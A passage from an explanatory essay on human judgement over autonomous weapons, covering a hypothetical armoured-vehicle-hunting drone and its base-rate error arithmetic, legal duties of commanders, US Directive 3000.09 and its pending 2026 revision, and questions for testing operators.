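Judgement, as Goldfarb and Lindsay use the term, includes deciding how many false alarms a navy should accept to stop one missile, and senior officers can decide that months in advance. In their terms, Riley was predicting when he identified the contact correctly. Their argument therefore doesn't imply that the person watching the screen will recognise a contact correctly, and someone who accepts all of it could still leave the identification to a machine.

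### Reducing uncertainty before the weapon is launched

A commander can also use judgement before any contact appears. *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025), an article by the law professor Charles Trumbull, describes a hypothetical drone that searches an area for armoured vehicles and attacks them by itself. It identifies 99% of armoured vehicles but mistakes 10% of school buses for them.

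The likelihood ratio of such an identification is 0.99/0.10, or 9.9. In an area with ten school buses for every armoured vehicle, about half of the drone's attacks would hit buses. If the commander finds an area with ten armoured vehicles for every bus, only about 1% would, even though the drone is no better at telling them apart there.

Trumbull suggests launching the drone at night, when buses are likely to be empty, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools. A smaller warhead would reduce the harm to people near a genuine target. He points out that under the law of armed conflict, combatants must make reasonable judgements in good faith on the information they have or should have, but need not be certain. People hold these duties and cannot delegate them to a machine.

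This approach suits the two left-hand columns of the table, and it does not depend on anyone noticing an error within seconds. Commanders have fewer such options in air defence because the attacker chooses the time and place, but they can still forbid automatic fire in a busy air corridor. The approach is weaker against an unprecedented tactic. The 99% and 10% figures come from tests, and Trumbull notes that a system may perform differently in new conditions. An enemy who put its troops in school buses would also invalidate the reasoning behind the limits.

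### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets United States policy on these weapons. The Department of Defense last revised it in January 2023 and summarises its main requirement as designing the weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also have performed well under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise or operate them must use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

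The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It also exempts some defensive systems from the review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need. These include operator-supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Much of the automation in naval air defence is therefore exempt from this review, although the requirement about human judgement still applies.

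On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, which put the deadline in early September (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The Office of Senator Gallego quotes the memorandum as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) expressed concern that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgement. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) discussed it in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether a new version has taken effect as of December 2026, so an assessor should check which text is in force.

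The 2023 version does require training, so that operators understand what a system can do and where its limits are. But a weapon can allow human judgement without the operator's judgement being any good. The directive sets no standard for how often an operator must be right when the weapon is wrong, and an assessor would need to ask:

1. Which kinds of contact has this operator identified without the weapon's help, and how often were they right?
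2. In unannounced tests, what share of the weapon's errors did the operator catch, and how many correct identifications did they wrongly reject?
3. Which information can the operator get that the weapon does not use, and is there time to get it?
4. How did the operator do against a tactic that neither they nor the weapon had met before?
5. Who repeats these tests after a software update or a change in the opponent's behaviour?
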